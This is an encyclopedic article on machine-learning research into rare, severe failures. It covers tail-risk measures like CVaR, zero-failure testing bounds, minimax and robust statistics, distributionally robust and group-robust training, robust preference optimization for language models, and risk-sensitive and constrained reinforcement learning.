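# Robustness and tail-risk research within machine learning

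## The claim that machine learning neglects rare failures

Critics, including some prominent machine learning researchers, say that the field as a whole optimizes average performance and neglects rare, severe failures. The expected harm from improbable but severe outcomes, such as the meltdown of a nuclear reactor, is called tail risk. Some researchers do work on these problems. Those who work on robustness study how a model behaves when inputs stop resembling the training data, when somebody alters an input on purpose, or when a very rare case does great harm. Statisticians have studied worst-case decisions since 1939, and AI companies now pay people to attack their own language models.

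### The claim in its proponents' words

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that in machine learning "the focus has generally been on the average-case accuracy of the system", while people who build safety-critical systems, whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, worry about worst-case accuracy (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). They want to be sure that the machine never hits a pedestrian or a factory worker. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, said that machine learning researchers "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", while safety engineers would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

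Both men served on the committee behind the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Pappas chaired the committee, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, paid for the report. The committee compared a score of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, with the same 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because the 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and the 10⁻⁹ has no unit. A camera that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour, so one error per billion images is 36,000 times as frequent as one error per billion hours. The committee also did not expect a single learned component to reach 10⁻⁹. It wrote that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that system designers can add radar, lidar, fault detection or a component that reports its own uncertainty.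 The gap is therefore between the accuracy of one component and the safety required of a whole system, and it shows that benchmark accuracy is not enough for safety but does not show that researchers ignore the problem.

Another argument, current since 2022 among researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend), rests on a comparison between the reliability of people and of AI systems. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, roughly one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. A similar estimate for airline pilots, based on 40 million flights a year, a handful of fatal crashes and 100 chances per flight to cause one, gives about one in a billion. By comparison, one research group working specifically on worst-case behavior had reached 99.997 percent reliability with text-generating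 models. That is one failure in about 33,000, some five orders of magnitude short of the estimate for drivers. The argument's author calls these figures rough but is confident that no reasonable correction would close the gap.

The comparison between human drivers and text generators is uneven, because it counts only deaths for the drivers but any failure for the generators. Drivers make plenty of mistakes that kill nobody, thanks to brakes, crash barriers and the reactions of other drivers. The argument about measurement is stronger. MNIST, a standard test of handwriting recognition, has 10,000 test images, a few of them ambiguous even to people, so nobody can use it to tell a model that is right 99.99 percent of the time from one that is right 99.9999 percent of the time.

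CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, framed the complaint in terms of guarantees instead of rates. It argued that control theory lets engineers validate an aircraft as having an extremely low chance of failure, while modern machine learning has nothing similar. By March 2026, the New Lines Institute's *The Safety-Critical Standard* (2026) had called for an initial investment of $80 million to $100 million over five years and an AI research institute under the National Science Foundation.

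### Average, tail and worst case

A loss function assigns a penalty to each thing a model does. Write ℓ(h; z) for the penalty that model h incurs on data point z. In the standard setting the designer wants a small expected loss, E[ℓ(h; Z)], over data points Z from one distribution. Since nobody knows that distribution, the training procedure minimizes the average over n examples instead:

(1/n) × [ℓ(h; z₁) + ℓ(h; z₂) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)]

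Statisticians call minimizing the average training loss empirical risk minimization. A small average loss in training carries over to new data only under some assumption, usually that the training and test points are independent draws from the same distribution. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, observed that a "good" result within this paradigm invariably means a small average test loss. Their survey, written from inside the field, therefore agrees with the critics on the narrow question of what the default is.

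The average is only one summary of a distribution of losses. The β-quantile is the smallest value x such that the loss stays at or below x with probability at least β; the median is the quantile at β = 0.5. The tail is whatever lies beyond some high quantile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure central to financial risk management, is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, gives it in the form that optimizers use, where L is the loss and 1 − β is the worst fraction:

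CVaR(L) = the minimum over θ of { θ + E[max(0, L − θ)] / (1 − β) }

Suppose a system has 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 99 have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 1,000. The median loss is 1, the mean is (99 + 1,000)/100 = 10.99, and the maximum is 1,000. The worst 5 percent of outcomes are the loss of 1,000 and four losses of 1, so the CVaR is (1,000 + 4)/5 = 200.8. With θ = 1, the formula gives the same value, 1 + (0.01 × 999)/0.05 = 200.8. A second system, for comparison, has a loss of 11 on every outcome.

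| Summary of the loss | 99 outcomes cost 1, one costs 1,000 | Every outcome costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 11 |
| 95% quantile | 1 | 11 |
| Mean | 10.99 | 11 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200.8 | 11 |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 11 |

A designer who minimizes the mean loss picks the system with the rare disaster by a hundredth of a point, whereas one who minimizes CVaR picks the other system by a wide margin. The 95 percent quantile doesn't help because it marks where the tail begins, not how bad the tail gets. The disaster contributes 10 of the mean's 10.99 points, but averaging lets 99 small losses offset a ruinous one. A measured average also includes the disaster only if it occurs in the data. In about 37 percent of samples of 100 independent draws, it doesn't occur, and the measured average is 1.

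All this depends on losses that differ in size. Researchers usually score a classifier 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the error rate p determines the whole distribution of losses. The average loss over the worst 5 percent of cases is p/0.05 when p is below 5 percent and 1 otherwise, so it never falls when p rises. Holland, building on earlier proofs, showed that a model with the lowest possible error rate therefore also has the lowest possible CVaR, and that the same holds for a wide range of other tail-sensitive criteria.

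Dietterich's "worst-case accuracy" must therefore mean either that some errors count more than others or that accuracy is measured in the least favorable situations, since it cannot be a new summary of the same list of right and wrong answers. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how errors can differ in severity. An autonomous Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies committee, the perception system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking. On a benchmark, such errors would have counted no more than mistaking one breed of dog for another.

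Worst-case performance means performance on the least favorable input, distribution or opponent within a stated set. Without a stated set, the worst case can be useless for comparing options. Holland and Tanabe give the example of guessing the mean of a bell curve. A draw can land arbitrarily far from any guess, so the worst squared error is infinite for every guess and the criterion cannot rank them. When the danger comes from an attacker, a threat model defines the set by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A typical threat model allows the attacker to alter the pixels of an image by no more than a fixed total amount.

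Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee traces it to three causes: training data that omit some operating conditions, training in simulation, and a change in the mix of cases. The change in mix is the most closely linked to averaging, because a learning algorithm tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 1 percent of common cases and 30 percent of rare ones. If 1 percent of all cases are rare, its overall error rate is 1.29 percent. In a hospital where 20 percent are rare, the same model's error rate is 6.8 percent.

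Small changes in conditions can make a system perform much worse. The committee also describes a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily outflew it.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose evaluators run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for p is the rate at which this probability equals 5 percent, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who might conclude too much from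 not yet having seen a disastrous complication.

Ten thousand tests without a failure thus put the failure rate below about 1 in 3,300. They cannot exclude a rate of 1 in 5,000, because a system that fails that often would still pass all 10,000 tests about 13.5 percent of the time. At a million uses a day, that system would fail about 200 times a day. Supporting Pappas's figure of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

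Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Ten thousand variations on a few fair-weather scenes provide far less evidence than 10,000 trials that meet those assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators recognize failures when they see them, and it limits only how often failures happen, not how bad they are.

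The opposite mistake is to read 3/n as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds adopted out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information and the full uncertainty instead. If one device has run 100 trials without a failure and another has run 10,000, a planner who treats the bounds as failure rates will call the first a hundred times as dangerous, when the only known difference is the number of trials. Researchers have methods for estimating rates too small to observe, but these require further assumptions.

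### Three versions of the claim

The claim that machine learning neglects rare failures can mean that research on them does not exist, that it makes up a small share of the field, or that it does not change what developers build and release. People switch between these meanings, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Machine learning does have research on tail risk, and neither Dietterich nor Pappas said otherwise. Holland and Tanabe needed a long survey to cover the alternatives to average loss, and in 2021 they saw a clear trend over the preceding five years toward methods that target other properties of the loss distribution.

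It is harder to say whether such research is a small share of the field. The National Academies committee wrote that much of the research community usually evaluates models only on accuracy for the specific task, and Dietterich's "generally" suggests the same. These judgments deserve weight because they come from experienced people, but neither is backed by a count of papers, researchers or money. Anyone making such a count would first have to decide what to include, since a paper on blurred photographs is about robustness but may have nothing to do with severe harm. Even if the share is small, the field is so large that it could still amount to a lot of research.

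For safety, the most important version of the claim is about what developers build and release, because research on CVaR would help little if companies still trained for average performance and released systems based on average scores. The National Academies committee found that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, partly because the statistical reasoning behind them gives too little weight to rare events. Its chapter on safety engineering also described contact between machine learning researchers and safety engineers as minimal. Yet its summary records some influence, since car makers have improved anomaly detection and restrict automated features in higher-risk situations. The committee assessed the field as of the end of 2024 and concentrated on machines that act in the physical world, such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids. It did not focus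 on chatbots, so its finding does not establish whether the claim holds for the language models that have since become the center of attention.

### Four questions for judging each tradition

Researchers have studied worst cases in many ways, and a result that sounds reassuring in one research tradition may be weak by the standards of another. Asking the same four questions about each result makes the results comparable.

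1. Which failures does it cover? Sensor noise, a deliberate attack and an object that nobody anticipated are different problems, and a defense against one may do nothing for the others.
2. Does it yield a bound, an estimate or only examples? The 3/n rule gives a bound. A tester who finds one way to make a system fail has an example, which proves that the failure is possible and leaves its frequency unknown.
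3. What does it assume about the distribution or the opponent? A bound from clean tests lapses when the conditions of use change, and a defense may not survive an attacker who departs from the threat model.
4. Does it affect training or release? Somebody has to train a model differently, restrict it, delay it or withdraw it because of the result.

Certified robustness methods for image classifiers provide the strongest kind of bound, a mathematical proof that no change to an image's pixels within a small set limit will alter the model's answer. The proof doesn't cover attackers who exceed that limit. The National Academies committee judged the classes of attack covered by such proofs to be highly restrictive, and wrote that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. Developers of those networks have to rely on testing, and n tests without a failure can only show, with 95% confidence,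 that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

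## Minimax decisions, robust statistics and distributionally robust training since 1939

Abraham Wald, a mathematician born in Austria-Hungary, published a general theory of statistical decisions in 1939, the year after he moved to the United States. In his theory, a statistician chooses a procedure without knowing the true state of the world. The procedure and the state together determine an expected loss, which Wald called the risk. The minimax rule is to choose the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. If R(s, d) is the risk of procedure d in state s, the statistician solves

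minimum over d of { maximum over s of R(s, d) }

Wald developed the theory through the 1940s, drawing on John von Neumann's mathematics of two-person games, and published the full version as *Statistical Decision Functions* in 1950. The maximum in his rule runs over states of the world, but the risk inside it is still an average over the samples the statistician might have drawn. Most later "worst-case" methods in machine learning have the same structure, so it matters what the maximum runs over and what the average can hide.

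A textbook example shows that a minimax rule can do badly on rare failures. A statistician observes X failures in 100 independent trials of a machine and estimates the failure rate p, with risk measured as expected squared error. The obvious estimate, X/100, has risk p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 when p is one half. The minimax estimate, (X + 5)/110, has risk 1/484, or about 0.0021, whatever p is, so it beats the obvious estimate only when p lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. At p = 0.01 its risk is about 21 times that of the obvious estimate, and after 100 trials without a failure it gives a failure rate of 4.5 percent. The least favorable state under squared error is a machine that fails half the time, and the minimax rule reduces the risk there by accepting less accuracy on reliable machines.

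### Corrupted data and the breakdown point

Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, applied minimax reasoning to bad data in 1964. He supposed that most observations come from a well-behaved distribution G, such as a bell curve, and that a small fraction ε come from some unknown distribution H:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Huber looked for the estimate of the center with the smallest large-sample variance under the worst symmetric contaminating distribution. His solution penalizes small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of any single observation.

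Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. It is the smallest fraction of the data that somebody must corrupt to push an estimate beyond any limit. Five numbers are enough to show the idea:

| Data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1,000 | 202.8 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1,000,000 | 200,002.8 | 4 |
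| 1,000,000, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 200,003.6 | 5 |

In a sample of five values where 3 and 5 are the values on either side of the median, corrupting one value can move the mean arbitrarily far but can move the median only as far as 3 or 5. Moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting three of the five values. In large samples, the breakdown point, which is the fraction of values that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far, is one half for the median and zero for the mean.

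Robust statistics in this sense conflicts with concern for tail risk. Huber's method gives less weight to extreme observations because they may be errors, whereas CVaR averages only the most extreme losses. If a dataset contains 99 losses of 1 and one loss of 1,000, an analyst can't tell from the numbers alone whether the large loss is a typing mistake or a disaster.

### What is worst-case in learning theory

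Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, founded the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A PAC guarantee holds for every distribution of the data, which sounds like a defense against the worst case. In the simplest version, the designer has a finite list of N candidate models, at least one of which never errs, and picks one that makes no mistakes on m training examples. A candidate with a true error rate above ε gets through all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). Adding this up over N candidates and setting the total to 5 percent gives, with 95 percent confidence,

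error rate ≤ (ln N + ln 20)/m

If a single model fixed in advance makes no errors on n test examples, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because ln 20 is about 3. If the model is instead chosen from a million candidates, the 3 rises to 16.8, so making no errors on 10,000 examples puts its error rate below 0.17 percent at the same confidence.

The guarantee bounds the average error on whichever distribution produced the training data, and it no longer holds if that distribution changes. Errors can also be concentrated in one group, so a model with an error rate of 0.17 percent could always be wrong about a group that makes up 0.17 percent of cases.

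Online learning assumes no data distribution. A learner makes predictions round by round while an opponent chooses the sequence of outcomes. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. James Hannan proved in 1957 that a learner can keep average regret close to zero against any sequence. A standard method since the late 1980s gives each of N predictors a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the learner's regret over T rounds is at most √((T/2) ln N). For ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or roughly 0.01 a round.

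Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the best predictor's, so it can be low even when losses are disastrous. If all ten predictors suffer the maximum loss in the same round, that round adds nothing to the regret, because the learner did as well as the best of them.

### The distributionally robust objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts Wald's maximum into the training of a model. The designer states a set U of distributions near the training distribution, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model h with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them:

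minimum over h of { maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(h; Z)] }

The maximum represents an imaginary opponent who sees the model and then picks the distribution. Two definitions of "near" are common. A set based on an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lets the opponent change how much each data point counts. A set based on the Wasserstein distance lets the opponent move the points themselves, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. Training with a Wasserstein set is closely related to training against deliberately altered inputs.

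CVaR is the simplest case of reweighting. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the largest weighted average loss an opponent can reach over n points by choosing weights that add up to 1, with none above 1/(αn). Each point starts with weight 1/n, so the opponent can raise a point's weight by at most a factor of 1/α. The opponent does best by giving the maximum weight to the αn largest losses, which makes CVaR the plain average of the worst fraction α of losses.

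The formula for CVaR that optimizers use follows in two lines. For any threshold θ, the weighted loss equals θ plus the weighted average of (ℓᵢ − θ), because the weights add up to 1. Dropping the negative terms and raising every remaining weight to its cap can only increase the sum, so

w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ ≤ θ + [max(0, ℓ₁ − θ) + … + max(0, ℓₙ − θ)]/(αn)

The two sides are equal when θ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins and the opponent chooses its best weights. In the earlier example of 99 losses of 1 and one of 1,000, with α = 0.05, each weight may rise from 0.01 to as much as 0.2. The opponent puts 0.2 on the loss of 1,000 and 0.2 on each of four losses of 1, which gives a CVaR of 200 + 0.8 = 200.8.

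When the opponent has very little room, DRO amounts to a penalty on variance. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, let the weights depart from 1/n only within a small ball, measured by the chi-square divergence, with radius ρ/n. Write each weight as 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ add up to zero and the radius limits the sum of their squares to 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most that the opponent can add to the mean loss is √(2ρs²/n), where s² is the variance of the losses in the sample. The opponent reaches this limit by making each uᵢ proportional to how far the loss lies above or below the mean, provided that no weight has to go negative. The robust loss is then

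mean loss + √(2ρ × variance/n)

For the system with the rare disaster, the variance is about 9,880. With n = 100 and ρ = 1, the penalty is about 14.1 and the robust loss about 25.0, compared with 11 for the system that loses 11 every time. The first system's plain mean was lower by a hundredth of a point, so even this small ball reverses the choice. The robust loss is also more practical to optimize, because it stays convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) whenever the original loss is, while penalizing variance directly usually gives a problem that nobody can solve reliably. In experiments, Duchi and Namkoong found that the robust loss improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones.

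But their ball shrinks as the data grow, so it protects against an unlucky sample and does little against later changes in the data distribution. Protecting against those changes requires a ball that keeps its size, which caused problems for the method.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO with f-divergences may not change which classifier is best. This is because, as with CVaR, when every mistake counts the same, the highest loss the opponent can cause depends only on the error rate. A model with a lower error rate therefore also has a lower robust loss, unless the opponent can already drive the loss to its maximum of 1.

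Hu and colleagues also found a similar limitation with the smoother losses that everybody uses in practice, even though these losses differ in size from one mistake to another. With unlimited data, an unrestricted choice of model and any of the usual smooth losses, the robust problem has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a restricted model, they showed for two-class problems that any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle under a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, so DRO has the problem that Huber set out to solve, because mislabeled examples have large losses and the opponent gives them the most weight.

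Their remedy was to have the user sort the training data into groups and let the opponent change only the share of each group, not the weight of individual points. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, allowing the mix of classes to shift within a fixed distance. On a census dataset called "adult", the error rate under the worst mix was 30.4 percent for both ordinary training and unstructured DRO, and 19.1 percent for the grouped version. Grouping also raised the ordinary error from 15.3 to 18.7 percent. On satellite images, grouping left the worst-mix error at about 39.5 percent and raised the ordinary error from 25.2 to 32.2 percent, while unstructured DRO did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

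Zhai and colleagues replied in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the negative result assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same input. For example, five classifiers might each be 90 percent accurate, with at least four of them right about every example. Any one of them alone has a CVaR of 1 over the worst 10 percent of examples, because it gets all of those wrong. If the system instead picks one of the five at random for each query, no example has more than a 20 percent chance of an error, and the CVaR falls to 0.2. Randomizing makes the system fairer, since nobody faces certain failure, but the average accuracy is still 90 percent, so the expected number of errors stays the same, as does the expected number of deaths if each error kills someone.

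### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the grouped approach to large neural networks. They studied spurious correlations, patterns that hold for most training examples but not all. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can score well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize hair color, and few photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually, but not always, indicate a contradiction.

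Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among the groups. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially when the group's loss is high, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. This is the weighting scheme used in online learning with the sign reversed, so a high loss increases a group's weight instead of reducing it. The method adds less than 5 percent to training time.

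With standard settings, ordinary training reached average test accuracies of 97.3 percent on Waterbirds, 94.8 on CelebA and 82.5 on MultiNLI, but only 60.0, 41.1 and 65.7 percent on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9 percent but barely changed it on the other two datasets. The networks were so large that they fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so the failures on rare groups appeared only on new data. When every training loss is near zero, the average loss and the largest group loss are both near zero, so minimizing one objective also nearly minimizes the other.

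The solution was to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by a penalty on large parameters up to 10,000 times the usual strength or by ending training early. A network that must make some training errors has to make them somewhere. Ordinary training then put them in the rare groups, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3 percent under the strong penalty, while group DRO reached 84.6 percent. Sagawa and colleagues then tuned all methods over a wide range of settings and included upweighting, which gives every group an equal share of the training:

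| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Upweighting, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but average accuracy falls by one to four points. Upweighting alone accounts for much of the improvement on the two image tasks, though on MultiNLI it slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is also an average over one group. A model that correctly classifies 91.4 percent of waterbirds on land gets about one in twelve wrong, an error rate far above what safety engineers ask for.

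### Do the weights matter at all?

The dependence on regularization, as statisticians call measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, turned out to have a mathematical explanation. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, considered every method that trains on a weighted average of losses, including methods that change the weights as they go. The class covers most versions of DRO. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, or ordinary training.)

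Zhai and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Weighting the examples changes the multiples, but it cannot take the parameters outside the space that the inputs span, and within that space exactly one setting fits all the answers. Every weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same model as ordinary training. They confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and extended the proof to very wide neural networks. They also proved that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably, which agrees with earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

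Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, had already given a partial answer for classification. They blamed the usual loss functions, whose penalty shrinks exponentially as the model grows more confident. Under such a loss, a linear classifier trained long enough converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which doesn't move that boundary. If the penalty shrinks more slowly, like 1/z instead of e^(−z), the final boundary does depend on the weights.

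For a simplified problem with one common and one rare class, Wang and colleagues proved that their loss can bring the test error to zero where the widest-margin classifier errs at least an eighth of the time. The rare class needed far more weight than is standard in textbook statistics. The weight had to be about the cube of the imbalance between the classes, so a ratio of 10 to 1 requires a weight of about 1,000. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat the standard one by up to 9 percentage points when both used weights. It performed about as well as the best rival correction, but was 2 points worse on one dataset.

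Reweighting can work in large networks, but only with a different loss, heavy regularization or early stopping. Adding a DRO objective to an otherwise standard training run may produce the same model as ordinary training.

### Preference training for language models

Developers usually finish training a language model by having people compare two responses to the same prompt, then adjusting the model toward the responses they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method since 2023, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, measured against a reference copy of the model. Its loss is an average over the recorded comparisons, so the majority's views dominate.

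Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced DPO's average loss with the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler ball around the comparison data. They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by one automated scorer and evaluated them on different scoring objectives. They reported that the robust versions consistently did better than plain DPO when the training and evaluation objectives differed. Changing the scoring objective only approximates a change in the population of users. Their theoretical guarantee covers a simplified class of models, and its error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

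Jian and Yang's *TPO* (2026) divided the uncertainty more finely by letting the opponent change three things, each within its own limit: the mix of user groups, the prompts within a group, and which response people prefer. Let m be the margin by which the model favors the recorded choice. Reversing the recorded preference raises the DPO loss by exactly m, so an opponent who may reverse it with probability ρ adds ρ × m whenever m is positive. This discourages the model from becoming very sure of any one comparison. Jian and Yang reported results better than or competitive with plain DPO and earlier robust variants.

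Their method has two limits that are serious for tail risk. First, the opponent cannot change the candidate responses, because the dataset fixes them. It can make an unpopular opinion more common or a prompt stranger, but it cannot introduce a dangerous response that nobody recorded. Second, the loss measures disagreement about which of two responses is better, and a comparison between two harmless jokes counts on the same scale as one between safe and lethal medical advice.

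### Who chooses the uncertainty set

In all this work the researcher chooses the set of distributions, and the guarantee is only as good as that choice. Sagawa and colleagues preferred named groups because a broad ball can produce an overly pessimistic model, trained for distributions that will never occur. Named groups avoid this, but somebody has to know in advance which attributes will matter, such as backgrounds or hair color, and label every training example for them. The size of the set is also a judgment. Hu and colleagues suggested adjusting it until the balance between ordinary accuracy and sensitivity to shift suits the user's purposes. This is reasonable when the engineer making the adjustment will bear the consequences of a failure, but less so when other people will.

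Some failures lie outside every set of this kind. An opponent who can only reweight the data cannot put weight on an event absent from the data. If a sample misses the one disaster in 100 outcomes, every loss in it is 1, so the CVaR and the loss under any other reweighting are also 1. Wasserstein sets can allow weight on unobserved points, but only within the distance the designer allowed.

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) distinguish reducing the worst losses, which is the aim of group DRO and CVaR training, from making the size of those losses predictable before release. A model can have small losses in every tested group and still have a rare kind of failure that appears only at the scale of deployment.

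The National Academies committee regarded distributionally robust learning as relevant to safety but unfinished. It wanted further work to place the method within a risk framework, and it warned that a single model built to withstand every distribution may be so conservative that it performs poorly. The committee suggested combining robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by switching between models as conditions change. It also proposed benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, specify how severe the harm in each could be, and require the expected harm to stay below a set limit across a range of scenario frequencies. The Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI datasets divide examples into groups but don't rate the severity of mistakes.

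## Risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning since 1972

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually model its world as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The standard aim is to maximize expected total reward,

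J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over episodes, so a policy that occasionally wrecks the robot can still score well if its other episodes earn enough. The agent also has to try actions to learn what they do, which means that it can cause damage during training as well as after release.

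### Exponential utility and worst-case learning

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected total with its certain equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a decision maker would accept in place of a gamble. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that adding a fixed sum to every outcome does not change anyone's attitude to the gamble. This assumption leads to an exponential utility function. For a total cost C and a cautious decision maker, the certain equivalent is

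(1/κ) × ln E[e^(κC)]

where a larger κ means more caution. When κ is small, the result is close to the mean plus κ/2 times the variance. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs factor out and the agent can plan its next step without keeping track of them.

Take a policy that costs nothing in 99.9 percent of episodes and 1,000 in the other 0.1 percent. Its mean cost is 1.

| κ | Certain equivalent of the cost |
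|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 314 |
| 0.1 | 931 |

The single parameter κ covers the whole range from the average to the worst case. Choosing κ is difficult because a tenfold change can turn a negligible risk into an intolerable one.

Matthias Heger went all the way to the worst case in 1994. He adapted Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future cost of taking action a in state s. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way toward each new observation. Heger's version can only raise it:

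Q(s, a) ← the larger of Q(s, a) and { c + γ × minimum over b of Q(s′, b) }

Here c is the cost just incurred, s′ is the next state and b is the next action. If the estimates start low, they rise toward the largest cost the agent could incur even if it chooses its actions well. The method ignores probabilities, so if a fatal crash is possible on every road, all routes have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to take the safer one. The estimates also leave out the cost of any disaster the agent has not yet experienced.

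### Constraints and the multiplier

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the framework that most later work uses. The designer defines a cost separately from the reward and sets a limit d on its expected total, J_C(π):

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Linear programming solves small problems of this kind exactly if the designer knows all the probabilities. For neural networks, researchers usually turn the constraint into a penalty, using a function called the Lagrangian:

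L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and changing the multiplier by the rule

λ ← the larger of 0 and { λ + η × (J_C(π) − d) }

where η sets the size of the step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compared λ to a fine for collisions. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Suppose that the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at zero:

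| Round | Average cost | Excess over the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.60 |

In the first round the multiplier is zero, so the agent ignores costs. In the second, each unit of cost subtracts 0.40 from the objective, so risky actions that earn less than 0.40 in reward per unit of cost now lower it. The multiplier rises as long as the average cost exceeds the limit, even while the cost is falling, so the cost can drop below the limit before the multiplier starts to decrease.

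A designer could also fix the penalty in advance, but small errors in its size can ruin the result. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. A penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced a policy with enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, the robot avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

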